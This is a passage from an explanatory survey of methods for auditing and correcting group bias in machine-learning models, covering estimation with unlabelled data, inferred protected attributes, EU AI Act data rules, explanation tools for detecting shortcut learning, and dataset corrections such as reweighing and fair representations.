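$$\widehat{\text{TPR}}=\frac{\sum_i D_i\hat m_i}{\sum_i\hat m_i}$$

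Here $D_i$ is 1 if the model classified the case as positive and 0 if it did not. For example, if three patients have estimated probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model flags the first two, the estimated true-positive rate is 1.4/1.5, or 93%.

The formula in step 2 may be wrong about individual patients. To keep these errors from distorting the group averages, the researchers always include the model's score and final decision among the predictors. The fitted probabilities then match the labelled cases on average, both among patients the model flagged and among those it didn't.

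The method was applied to a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, it reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, which narrows the intervals by at least about a quarter. The intervals still included zero, so the audit did not find a significant difference.

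Unlabelled data can also make an audit worse, as with beta calibration, an older method that assumes a particular mathematical relationship between scores and labels. In a simulation where that assumption was false, the method's 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labelled cases, and less than 40% with 1,000. The extra labels made the intervals narrower without correcting the error.

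Infairness requires the labelled cases to be a random sample, either of everyone or within each group. A lender that knows only whether approved applicants repaid doesn't meet this condition, but it would if it approved applicants at random or reviewed randomly chosen files. Even with random sampling, the intervals missed the true gap more often than they should when there were only 100 labels in total.

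### When the protected attribute is missing

If the records don't contain each applicant's group, the lender can ask. Self-reporting is the natural choice for characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, but not everyone will answer. Suppose 80% of approved applicants reply and only 40% of refused ones. If both groups respond this way, the approval rates among those who reply are 67% for group A and 46% for group B, so the gap is still about 20 points. If only group B responds this way, and group A's response rate doesn't depend on the decision, the measured gap falls to 4 points. Asking before the decision would avoid this distortion.

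When group membership isn't recorded, an auditor can infer it from names or addresses. Suppose a district has 150 applicants from group B and 80 from group A. If an applicant from that district has a surname three times as common in group B as in group A, the odds that the applicant belongs to group B are 450 to 80, or a probability of about 85%. This calculation assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group, which may not be true.

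Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research that found such inferences unreliable for measuring disparities. The direction of the error depends on whether the clue itself is connected to the decision. Suppose the auditor assigns everyone in District X to group B and everyone else to group A:

- **The decision depends on group but not on district.** The lender approves 37% of the inferred group B (85 of 230) and 49% of the inferred group A (375 of 770). The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20, because each inferred group contains people from the other.
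- **The lender also penalises the district.** It approves 20% of the residents of District X from either group, with the same total approvals for each group as before. The measured gap is 34 points, because the inference selects the people whom the penalty affects.

Inferring group membership from surnames can cause the same errors. If underwriters treat applicants with distinctive surnames worse, this method will tend to overstate the gap for the group as a whole.

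Using probabilities instead of assigning everyone to one group doesn't necessarily help. In the case without a district penalty, counting each resident of District X as 65% group B and everyone else as 6% gives a gap of only 8 points. A better check is to ask a random sample of applicants for their group, then compare the inferred labels and the resulting gap with those based on their answers.

### EU rules on looking for bias

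Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*), requires providers of high-risk systems that use trained models to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will affect. The article sets no minimum sample size or acceptable difference between groups, so providers must decide how precise their measurements should be.

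These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. For high-risk systems that fall under EU product safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the date that applies to them are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

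The rules on using sensitive data for these checks already apply. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its permission to use such data to a new Article 4a. The old provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers the organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, but it does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias. It applies to special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

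The new article keeps the requirement of strict necessity, although the European Commission had proposed a lower standard of simple necessity. As the National Law Review reports, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary, and legislators restored that standard, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An organisation must also meet six conditions:

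- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and similar identifiers with codes.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people can see the data.
- It does not transfer the data to other parties or give them access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
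- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Zaccour and colleagues' results on synthetic data could help an organisation meet the first condition, since they show that artificial records can hide a real gap. Read literally, the fourth condition is a problem for independent audits because it prevents a company from using this permission to give an outside auditor individual records of applicants' ethnicity. The company could still calculate the counts itself and publish them with privacy noise. An auditor could use them to measure gaps for large groups, but the noise could overwhelm the results for small ones, and she would have to trust the company's counts.

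## Using explanation tools to find and correct shortcuts learned from data

Checks on a dataset work best when the auditor knows what to look for, such as a group's share of the data or a suspicious label. But a shortcut can be almost anything, including a scanner's colour tint. Explanation tools may help because they start from what the trained model responds to. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" in this way. That word was obviously irrelevant, but most shortcuts are harder to recognise.

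### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added shortcuts to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background that marked a single class. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They classed the model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the marked class, and as clean if fewer than 10% did.

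When the researchers knew the shortcut and tested images that contained it, feature attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut may look only at images without it, and on those images the explanations did not conclusively distinguish models that relied on the shortcut from clean models. Attributions also caused false alarms by suggesting that clean models relied on a shortcut.

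The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Different participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a given concept. Participants who weren't told about possible shortcuts could not detect them with any of these tools. Among those who were told, only TCAV helped, and only with visible shortcuts. TCAV can't discover an unsuspected shortcut because the user has to supply the concept to test.

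Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, attributed the problem partly to how Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations. In a simulation, they measured the similarity between the explanations of clean and shortcut-reliant models on images without the shortcut. Ideal attribution maps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished perfect explanations from useless ones.

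The researchers instead trained a classifier to judge from an explanation alone whether the model behind it relied on a shortcut. On simple drawn shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained information that people often can't see. But the classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labeled by whether they used that same shortcut. An auditor who has one model and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut has no such labeled set, so she needs a procedure that suggests what to look for.

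### Sorting explanations into strategies

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method from 2019, looks for patterns across many explanations:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example with $\exp\bigl(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\bigr)$, and link each map to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use these links to reduce each map to a few coordinates, and group maps that lie close together.
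4. Look at the images in each group and decide whether the model is using a legitimate strategy.

If half the zeros in a collection of handwritten digits are red, the explanation maps form two clusters, one where the model relies on colour and one where it relies on shape.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on five image tasks with known shortcuts. They made two versions of each task except Follicles. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and its smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, with at least 100 images in every group.

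| Task | What the model should use | Shortcut | Accuracy of SpRAy's labels, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82% to 100% |
| CelebA Smiling | The mouth | Opacity of a watermark | 20% to 99% in one version, unusable in the other |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | Unusable in both versions |
| Camelyon17 (breast cancer) | Cell structure | Colour tint that differs between hospitals | 65% to nearly 100% in one version, unusable in the other |
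| Follicles (ovarian tissue) | Number of cell layers | Size of the follicle | 63% to 97% |

SpRAy worked well only when the shortcut was simple. In the 20% case, it put 30 images into a group that should have had 10, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

SpRAy may have found other shortcuts in some of the cases counted as failures. In one version of Camelyon17, it separated out images with a black bar across them, which happened to occur only in healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. The model may have been using these patterns too, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

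The published accuracies probably overstate how well the method works. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone who didn't would get the same results.

### From text patterns to verified shortcuts

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to suggest shortcuts and then test whether a classifier relies on them. Their system works as follows:

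1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for a negation.
2. The software runs the programs on the training data and keeps patterns that are associated with a label, provided the association recurs in texts it held back.
3. It screens each pattern on real counter-examples, which are texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The pattern passes if the classifier gives these texts the associated label more often than it does texts without the pattern.
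4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
5. The pattern counts as a shortcut if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by a statistically significant amount of more than 3 percentage points on average.

The researchers applied UNMASK to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as e-SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, including known ones such as negation and shared words. The last step confirmed that BERT (2018) relied on nine of them and RoBERTa (2019), another language model, on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher in pairs with this pattern,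 but neither model relied on it.

A control experiment tested words associated with positive or negative reviews. These words are legitimate evidence, so a rewrite that keeps the sentiment should not change the prediction. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, but the control used only one model and one seed.

A pattern that barely passes needs further checking. When the researchers checked 100 rewritten texts, the correct label had changed in six. If each of those six lowered the probability by 50 points, they alone would lower the average by 3 points. UNMASK removes patterns together when they occur in the same text, which can overstate the effect of each. It can only find shortcuts that a simple program can detect, so it misses others, such as a writer's style.

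### Concepts behind a model's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for a model's shortcuts by examining the images it misclassifies. They need the correct class of each image but no group labels. They split the model's internal activations into a few concepts, such as "sea" or "feathers". For each misclassified image, they use the gradient to move the activations one step towards the correct answer and record which concepts appear or disappear.

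Suppose a model calls a waterbird a landbird because the photograph shows it in a forest. If the correction adds "sea", the model was probably relying on the sea to recognise waterbirds. The score for a concept $k$ is

$$S_k=\tfrac12\bigl(E_{\text{FN}}+E_{\text{FP}}\bigr)$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of missed waterbirds to which the correction adds the concept, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the net share of false waterbirds from which it removes the concept. If the shares are 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.65. The researchers treat anything above 0.55 as a likely shortcut. They set this threshold using photographs whose backgrounds they already knew, so the method isn't entirely independent of such information.

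They then removed the suspected concepts from the activations without retraining the model. On Waterbirds, a dataset where the background predicts the type of bird, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. On CelebA Blond, it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% and 45.4%, so the choice of concepts mattered. None of the concepts in CelebA corresponded closely to gender, and some seemed to represent hair length or make-up.

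On coloured digits, the same correction lowered worst-group accuracy from about 31% to 30%, 23% or 15%, depending on which images the researchers used for the audit, though the results varied widely between runs. They suspect that the model's representations of colour and shape overlapped, so removing one damaged the other. Correcting a model that had not learned the shortcut also lowered its accuracy, from 88% to 82% or 76%. An auditor should therefore confirm that a model uses a concept before suppressing it, and then test the corrected model on every group.

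### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

An auditor who already has a concept in mind can train a concept probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept in a model's activations. The probe's weights define a direction that is supposed to represent the concept. TCAV and some correction methods use such directions.

A probe can be accurate without representing the right concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes with an average accuracy of 81% for 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged and trained a second probe to recognise those. Although the second probe was trained without any examples of the concept, it detected the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

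The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". The car probe, for example, responded to roads and vegetation, so erasing its direction could remove information that the model needs for other purposes. Probes did better when they ignored an object's position and learned from its outlines. An auditor should at least test the car probe on cars without roads and roads without cars.

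### Methods for correcting the model

Most correction methods need group labels, which combine the class with the shortcut. In CelebA Smiling, one group is smiling people with a faint watermark. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the model to do better on whichever group has the largest error:

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $L_g$ is its average error on group $g$. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, using the same number of examples from each group. It assumes that the model has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight.

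UNMASK can supply the groups for DFR. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as religious minorities can become a shortcut for "toxic". BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. Its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. DFR did not help on the sentence pairs, where a different correction worked best.

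Two methods that Delzer and Bender tested use a concept direction $v$. P-ClArC replaces the part of each activation $a$ that lies along $v$ with a neutral value:

$$a'=a-\bigl(v\cdot(a-z)\bigr)v$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. RR-ClArC continues training and adds a penalty when the output changes along $v$. Both need group labels to find the direction.

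Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed as well. Suppose it makes a watermark bolder and the model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling". The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training data under its original label. This gives the model more examples of a group it had rarely seen: watermarked images of people who aren't smiling.

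### Corrections with and without explanation tools

Delzer and Bender applied all five methods to the same starting models. For each task, the table shows the uncorrected model's average accuracy across the four groups, in percent, followed by the change each method made, in percentage points. The methods that need group labels received correct ones. All the methods except DFR and Group DRO use explanations.

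| Task | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
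| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Average | 64.7 | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD came first in six of the nine cases. Their advantage is less clear for the worst-treated group, where accuracy averaged 22% before correction, 36% with DFR, 48% with both Group DRO and P-ClArC, 61% with RR-ClArC and 63% with CFKD. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%, and the researchers could not explain why.

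Unlike the other methods, CFKD also had help from a teacher, a second model trained on balanced data without the shortcut. A human expert would normally do this job and would have to judge 4,000 images, four altered versions of each of 1,000 originals. Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and both researchers worked on a later paper about it, so this is not an independent test.

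The small datasets put DFR at a particular disadvantage. In most cases it had only 32 images to learn from, and the model already classified nearly all of them correctly. On Follicles, where it had 372 images, it came second. The older methods can do very well with plenty of labelled examples. Vitry and colleagues cite worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR and 91.4% for Group DRO, far above the 63.8% from suppressing concepts. However, the DFR and Group DRO results came from a larger network.

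SpRAy's labels were good enough to use in five of the nine cases. In those five, replacing the correct labels with SpRAy's lowered the average from 69.6% to 65.7% for DFR, from 71.0% to 70.2% for Group DRO, from 77.6% to 74.3% for P-ClArC and from 79.1% to 75.8% for RR-ClArC. CFKD, which doesn't use the labels, averaged 85.0%.

### Tuning with two examples

Testers normally choose each correction method's settings by comparing results on validation data. In every task except Follicles, the smallest groups had only two validation images, so measured accuracy on each could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time will get both images right in a quarter of cases. If a tester tries 20 settings that all produce such models, about five will score 100% on such a group.

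This made the choice of settings unreliable, especially for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied near the start of the network, but a middle layer worked best on the test images. Wrong group labels made the choice even less reliable. With SpRAy's labels on Follicles, choosing among the leading RR-ClArC models by validation accuracy was little better than picking one at random. The chosen model's average group accuracy was 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%.

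The tester needs more examples from the rare group. Moving the eight training images into the validation set would have brought the group's total there to only ten. If a model classified eight of those ten correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the group would still run from about 44% to 97%.

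## Correcting a dataset before training

Correcting a trained model takes examples from rare groups, which testers often lack. When an auditor has found prejudice in the data, the developer can correct the data first and then train any kind of model on it. The choice of correction depends on the form of prejudice:

| Form of prejudice | Corrections that could help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Underrepresentation | Collecting more data, resampling, synthetic data | The added records have the same faults as the old ones |
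| Label bias | A better label, relabelling, reweighing | The correction introduces errors if the labels were accurate |
| Proxies | Removing or editing features, learned fair representations | Combinations of features still reveal the group, or useful information disappears |

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

The simplest correction is to delete the group column, but this can widen the gap between groups. Suppose the hypothetical lender's past decisions depended on group but not on district. As in the earlier example, it approved 37% of applicants from District X and 49% of the rest, so a new model trained only on the district would give them scores of 0.37 and 0.49. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.4, it approves everyone outside District X, which includes 90% of group A and 25% of group B. The gap in approval rates grows from 20 percentage points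 to 65. A model with more features would be less extreme, but it could still use the district as a proxy for group.

Deletion sometimes works well. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), it did better than explicit fairness corrections on synthetic lending data, possibly because the synthetic records had weaker proxies than real ones.

The developer can delete the strongest proxies too, which helped with the Adult census records but made little difference in Folktables. However, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* distinguishes simple proxies (single features) from complex ones (sets of features). Suppose half of each group rents and half of each group owns a car. In group A the renters own the cars, and in group B the homeowners do. Neither feature alone reveals anything about group, but together they identify it exactly. Deleting features according to their individual correlation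 with group would leave both in place.

### Collecting more data and resampling

More data helps only if the new labels are sound. If the same underwriters decided on 600 more applicants from group B in the same way, they would approve about 180 and refuse about 420. Group B would be better represented, but its approval rate would still be 30%.

Resampling copies or discards existing records. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) describes two versions. Uniform resampling copies records from smaller groups until the groups are the same size. In the loan data, this adds three copies of every group B record and again leaves the approval rates at 50% and 30%. Preferential resampling copies or discards records close to the boundary between approval and refusal, where the model is least certain.

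To remove the gap, the developer has to resample by group and label together. If group and label were independent, the 1,000 records would contain 368 approvals and 432 refusals in group A, and 92 approvals and 108 refusals in group B. To reach those numbers, the developer has to discard 32 approvals from group A and 32 refusals from group B, and copy 32 refusals from group A and 32 approvals from group B. Discarding records loses information that the copies don't replace.

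### Reweighing

Reweighing keeps every record and changes how much each one counts during training. A record from group $s$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(s,y)=\frac{P(S=s)\,P(Y=y)}{P(S=s,\;Y=y)}$$

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. Under independence, approved applicants from group B would make up 0.2 × 0.46 = 9.2% of the loan data. They make up only 6%, so each gets a weight of 0.092/0.06, or about 1.53.

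| Group and decision | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 400 | 0.92 | 368 |
| A, refused | 400 | 1.08 | 432 |
| B, approved | 60 | 1.53 | 92 |
| B, refused | 140 | 0.77 | 108 |

The weighted approval rate is now 46% in both groups (368/800 and 92/200). During training, the software multiplies the model's error on each record by that record's weight.

In a logistic regression that includes group as a feature, the weights roughly double the odds of approval for group B (1.53/0.77) and cut them by about 15% for group A (0.92/1.08). A group B applicant with a 40% predicted chance of approval moves up to 57%, while a group A applicant with a 52% chance moves down to 48%. A lender that approves everyone above 50% would now approve the group B applicant and reject the group A applicant.

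Whether these changes are improvements depends on how accurate the labels are. If the lender wrongly refused 40 people in group B, half of each group deserved approval. Reweighing then brings group B's approval rate much closer to half, but takes group A's slightly below half. If every decision was right, the groups do differ, and the weights train the model to approve unqualified people in group B and refuse qualified people in group A. The loan records look the same in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence about the labels before using the weights.

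### Who bears the cost when the labels are accurate

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm from reweighing in simulated data with accurate labels. Each dataset contained 10,000 people, and models had to detect which of them had a condition. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the people, and about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of group B. They ran each of the six combinations 3,000 times and trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a neural network, with and without reweighing.

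Reweighing had almost no effect when the condition was equally common in both groups. When it was more common in one group, reweighing narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases, partly because the model missed more cases in that group. The table shows the results for logistic regression.

| Group where the condition was more common | Prevalence there and in the other group | Rise in its rate of missed cases | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
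|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 13.5%, 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half the population | 13.5%, 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| Half the population | 10%, 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| Majority (80%) | 10%, 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

The rate of missed cases rose from 30.7% to 36.8% for the minority and fell only from about 41% to 39% for the majority. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that apparent improvement was levelling down, meaning it came from worse results for the minority.

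Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier, so it did not reveal the increase in missed cases among the minority. In a population of 10,000, the model would miss about 16 more cases among the 2,000 people in the minority and about 17 fewer among the 8,000 in the majority, so the changes almost cancel out.

Reweighing harms small groups most because it moves each group's predictions towards the overall prevalence, which is always closer to the larger group's. Here the overall prevalence was 10.7%, close to the majority's 10% but well below the minority's 13.5%. The minority's rate of missed cases rose under every classifier, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With the decision tree, reweighing turned a 0.3-point gap into a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction.

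The rate of missed cases fell by 11.2 points in a minority where the condition was less common, and rose by 2.0 in the majority. Reweighing can also be right when records undercount a group's cases. The researchers cite postpartum depression, for which women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened. If many of their cases go unrecorded, the condition looks rarer among them than it is, and raising their predicted risk may correct the error.

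The researchers used a cut-off of 0.5 for every decision, and the models in their simulations could tell the groups apart only through the group column. Hospitals often leave race out of their models, and the effect may differ when a model infers it from proxies. The researchers advise checking each group's error rates before and after reweighing, which would reveal the harm in either case.

Other researchers have adapted the weights to different kinds of data. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends them to models that predict a quantity, such as the size of a loan, and is meant to give equal predictions for people with the same true outcome. This avoids treating a real difference between groups as prejudice if the recorded outcomes are accurate. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for records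 that arrive continuously, which gives recent records more influence and caps extreme weights. On the paper's simulated loan data, which had prejudice deliberately built in, reweighing did not rank first for fairness in any of 16 scenarios.

### Relabelling

Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes. One version, called massaging, flips selected labels to bring the groups' rates closer together. In the loan data, changing 32 refusals in group B to approvals and 32 approvals in group A to refusals would give both groups an approval rate of 46%. The software usually picks borderline cases, but there is no evidence that those 64 decisions were wrong.

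If a review of the files shows which refusals were wrong, the developer should correct those instead. Correcting all 40 in the earlier example would raise group B's approval rate to 50% without changing any labels in group A.

### The disparate impact remover

The disparate impact remover edits the features. It gives every group the same distribution of values for a feature while keeping the order of people within each group. If $F_s$ gives a person's rank within group $s$ as a fraction from 0 to 1, and $F$ is the shared distribution, the new value is

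$$\tilde x=F^{-1}\bigl(F_s(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose the median income is £30,000 in group A and £24,000 in group B, and the shared distribution has a median of £27,000. The middle earner in each group then has a recorded income of £27,000, so the model can't use income to tell the two apart. The data also no longer shows that the earner from group A has £6,000 more with which to repay a loan.

The method only works on features whose values can be ordered, so it can't edit a feature such as home district. It also treats features one at a time, so combinations such as renting a home and owning a car can still reveal the group.

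### Learned fair representations

A learned fair representation replaces each person's features with a new list of numbers, which should help predict the label without revealing the group. The original method, from 2013, describes people by their similarity to a small set of typical profiles and tries to match both groups to each profile equally often. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) uses two neural networks instead. One produces the new numbers, while the other tries to guess the group from them, and training rewards the first for making the second fail. Most versions minimise a combination of two errors:

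$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{task}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{fair}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the numbers predict the label, $L_{\text{fair}}$ measures how much they reveal about the group, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two.

If fairness is weighted too heavily, the method can destroy the data. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, applied four corrections to three datasets and measured the results before training any model. The fourth, optimised pre-processing, makes small random changes to features and labels. Each table cell gives the percentage-point gap between groups in their rates of favourable labels, then the share of all labels that were favourable.

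| Correction | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5, 24% | 13.5, 53% | 7.5, 70% |
| Reweighing | 0, 24% | 0, 53% | 0, 70% |
| Learned fair representations | 4.3, 10% | 0.8, 3% | 0, 100% |
| Disparate impact remover | 19.5, 24% | 13.5, 53% | 7.5, 70% |
| Optimised pre-processing | 5.0, 25% | 5.4, 53% | 5.2, 69% |

On German Credit, learned fair representations gave all 1,000 applicants the favourable label, which made the groups equal but the labels useless. On COMPAS, the method left only 161 of 5,278 people with a favourable label. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable labels fell to 0.8 percentage points because both rates were very low, but one group was still about a fifth less likely to have a favourable label (a ratio of 0.79). A developer should therefore check the share of favourable labels as well as the gap.

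Two other results in the table are less informative than they look. Reweighing scores zero because the formula guarantees it. The disparate impact remover appears to have no effect because it doesn't change labels, and most of the researchers' measures at this stage used only labels.

They also trained a logistic regression on the reweighed Adult data. The gaps between groups were generally smaller than without reweighing, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, was about the same. As in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, this average can't show which group the new errors affect.

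Learned representations can also fail to hide the protected attribute. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six datasets, with about 225,000 training runs. They then used software that tries many kinds of model to predict the protected attribute from the representations. Its predictions fell to the level of guessing for methods that add randomness or round values coarsely when $\gamma$ was high, but often stayed well above that level for four others, including the 2013 method.

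The researchers explain this with a theorem about networks that turn every distinct input into a distinct output. Since such a network never merges two people, an ideal observer could still work out which input produced each output. In symbols,

$$I(Z;S)=I(X;S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $X$ the original features, $Z$ the new numbers and $S$ the protected attribute. The information may be harder to extract, but none of it has gone. Some common networks do merge inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the researchers found leaks in one of those too.

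Some of the methods that leaked people's group still produced only small gaps in decisions between groups. This may be because a model that predicts poorly barely distinguishes between people, so it often treats groups similarly. A lender whose decisions looked fair could therefore still reveal each applicant's group if it gave the new numbers to another company as anonymous data.

### Swapping and removing words in text

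In text, ordinary words such as "she" often reveal a person's group. Deleting those words has the same weakness as deleting a column. *fairBERTs* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with no explicitly gendered word, where the name "Sally" still reveals the person's gender. The paper also found that language models trained without a correction encoded gender in their internal representations of the text. Filtering out biased passages has a similar limit, since a model can acquire a bias about a subject from text that never mentions that subject.

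Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each text with the group terms swapped, so "the nurse finished her shift" also appears with "his", and the training data contains both versions equally often. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compared this method with adding synthetic examples written by a language model. The difference in a classifier's accuracy between texts about men and texts about women was 7.2 percentage points without correction, 0.7 with swapping and 1.9 with the synthetic examples. Swapping slightly lowered overall accuracy, to 95.6%. The paper favors the synthetic examples because their wording is more varied, although swapping reduced the accuracy difference more.

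A program trained on the lender's records to generate synthetic loan applicants will also learn to mark most of group B as refused. The developer has to correct the labels first or generate the outcomes in some other way.

Swapping can also help with the much larger collections of text used to train language models. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions and continued training models on the altered text. The models had been more accurate on sentences that fit a stereotype than on sentences that contradict it. The swaps narrowed this difference in models of two sizes, both for professions associated with men and for those associated with women.

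Automatic swaps can produce nonsense, especially in medicine. To audit language models, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped gender and first names in descriptions of emergency patients. It left out 22 cases that the swap would have made implausible, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints. Swapping terms in training data without such exclusions would teach the model false medical facts.

### Rebalancing images

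Before rebalancing an image dataset, a developer has to choose a target. For pictures of engineers, the target could be equal numbers of men and women or the proportions in the real workforce. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, found both targets in the literature they reviewed.

Correcting a dataset to meet a target doesn't guarantee that the model's output will meet it. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data but only about 10% of those the model generated. They argue that image generators tend to exaggerate the most common version of a subject.

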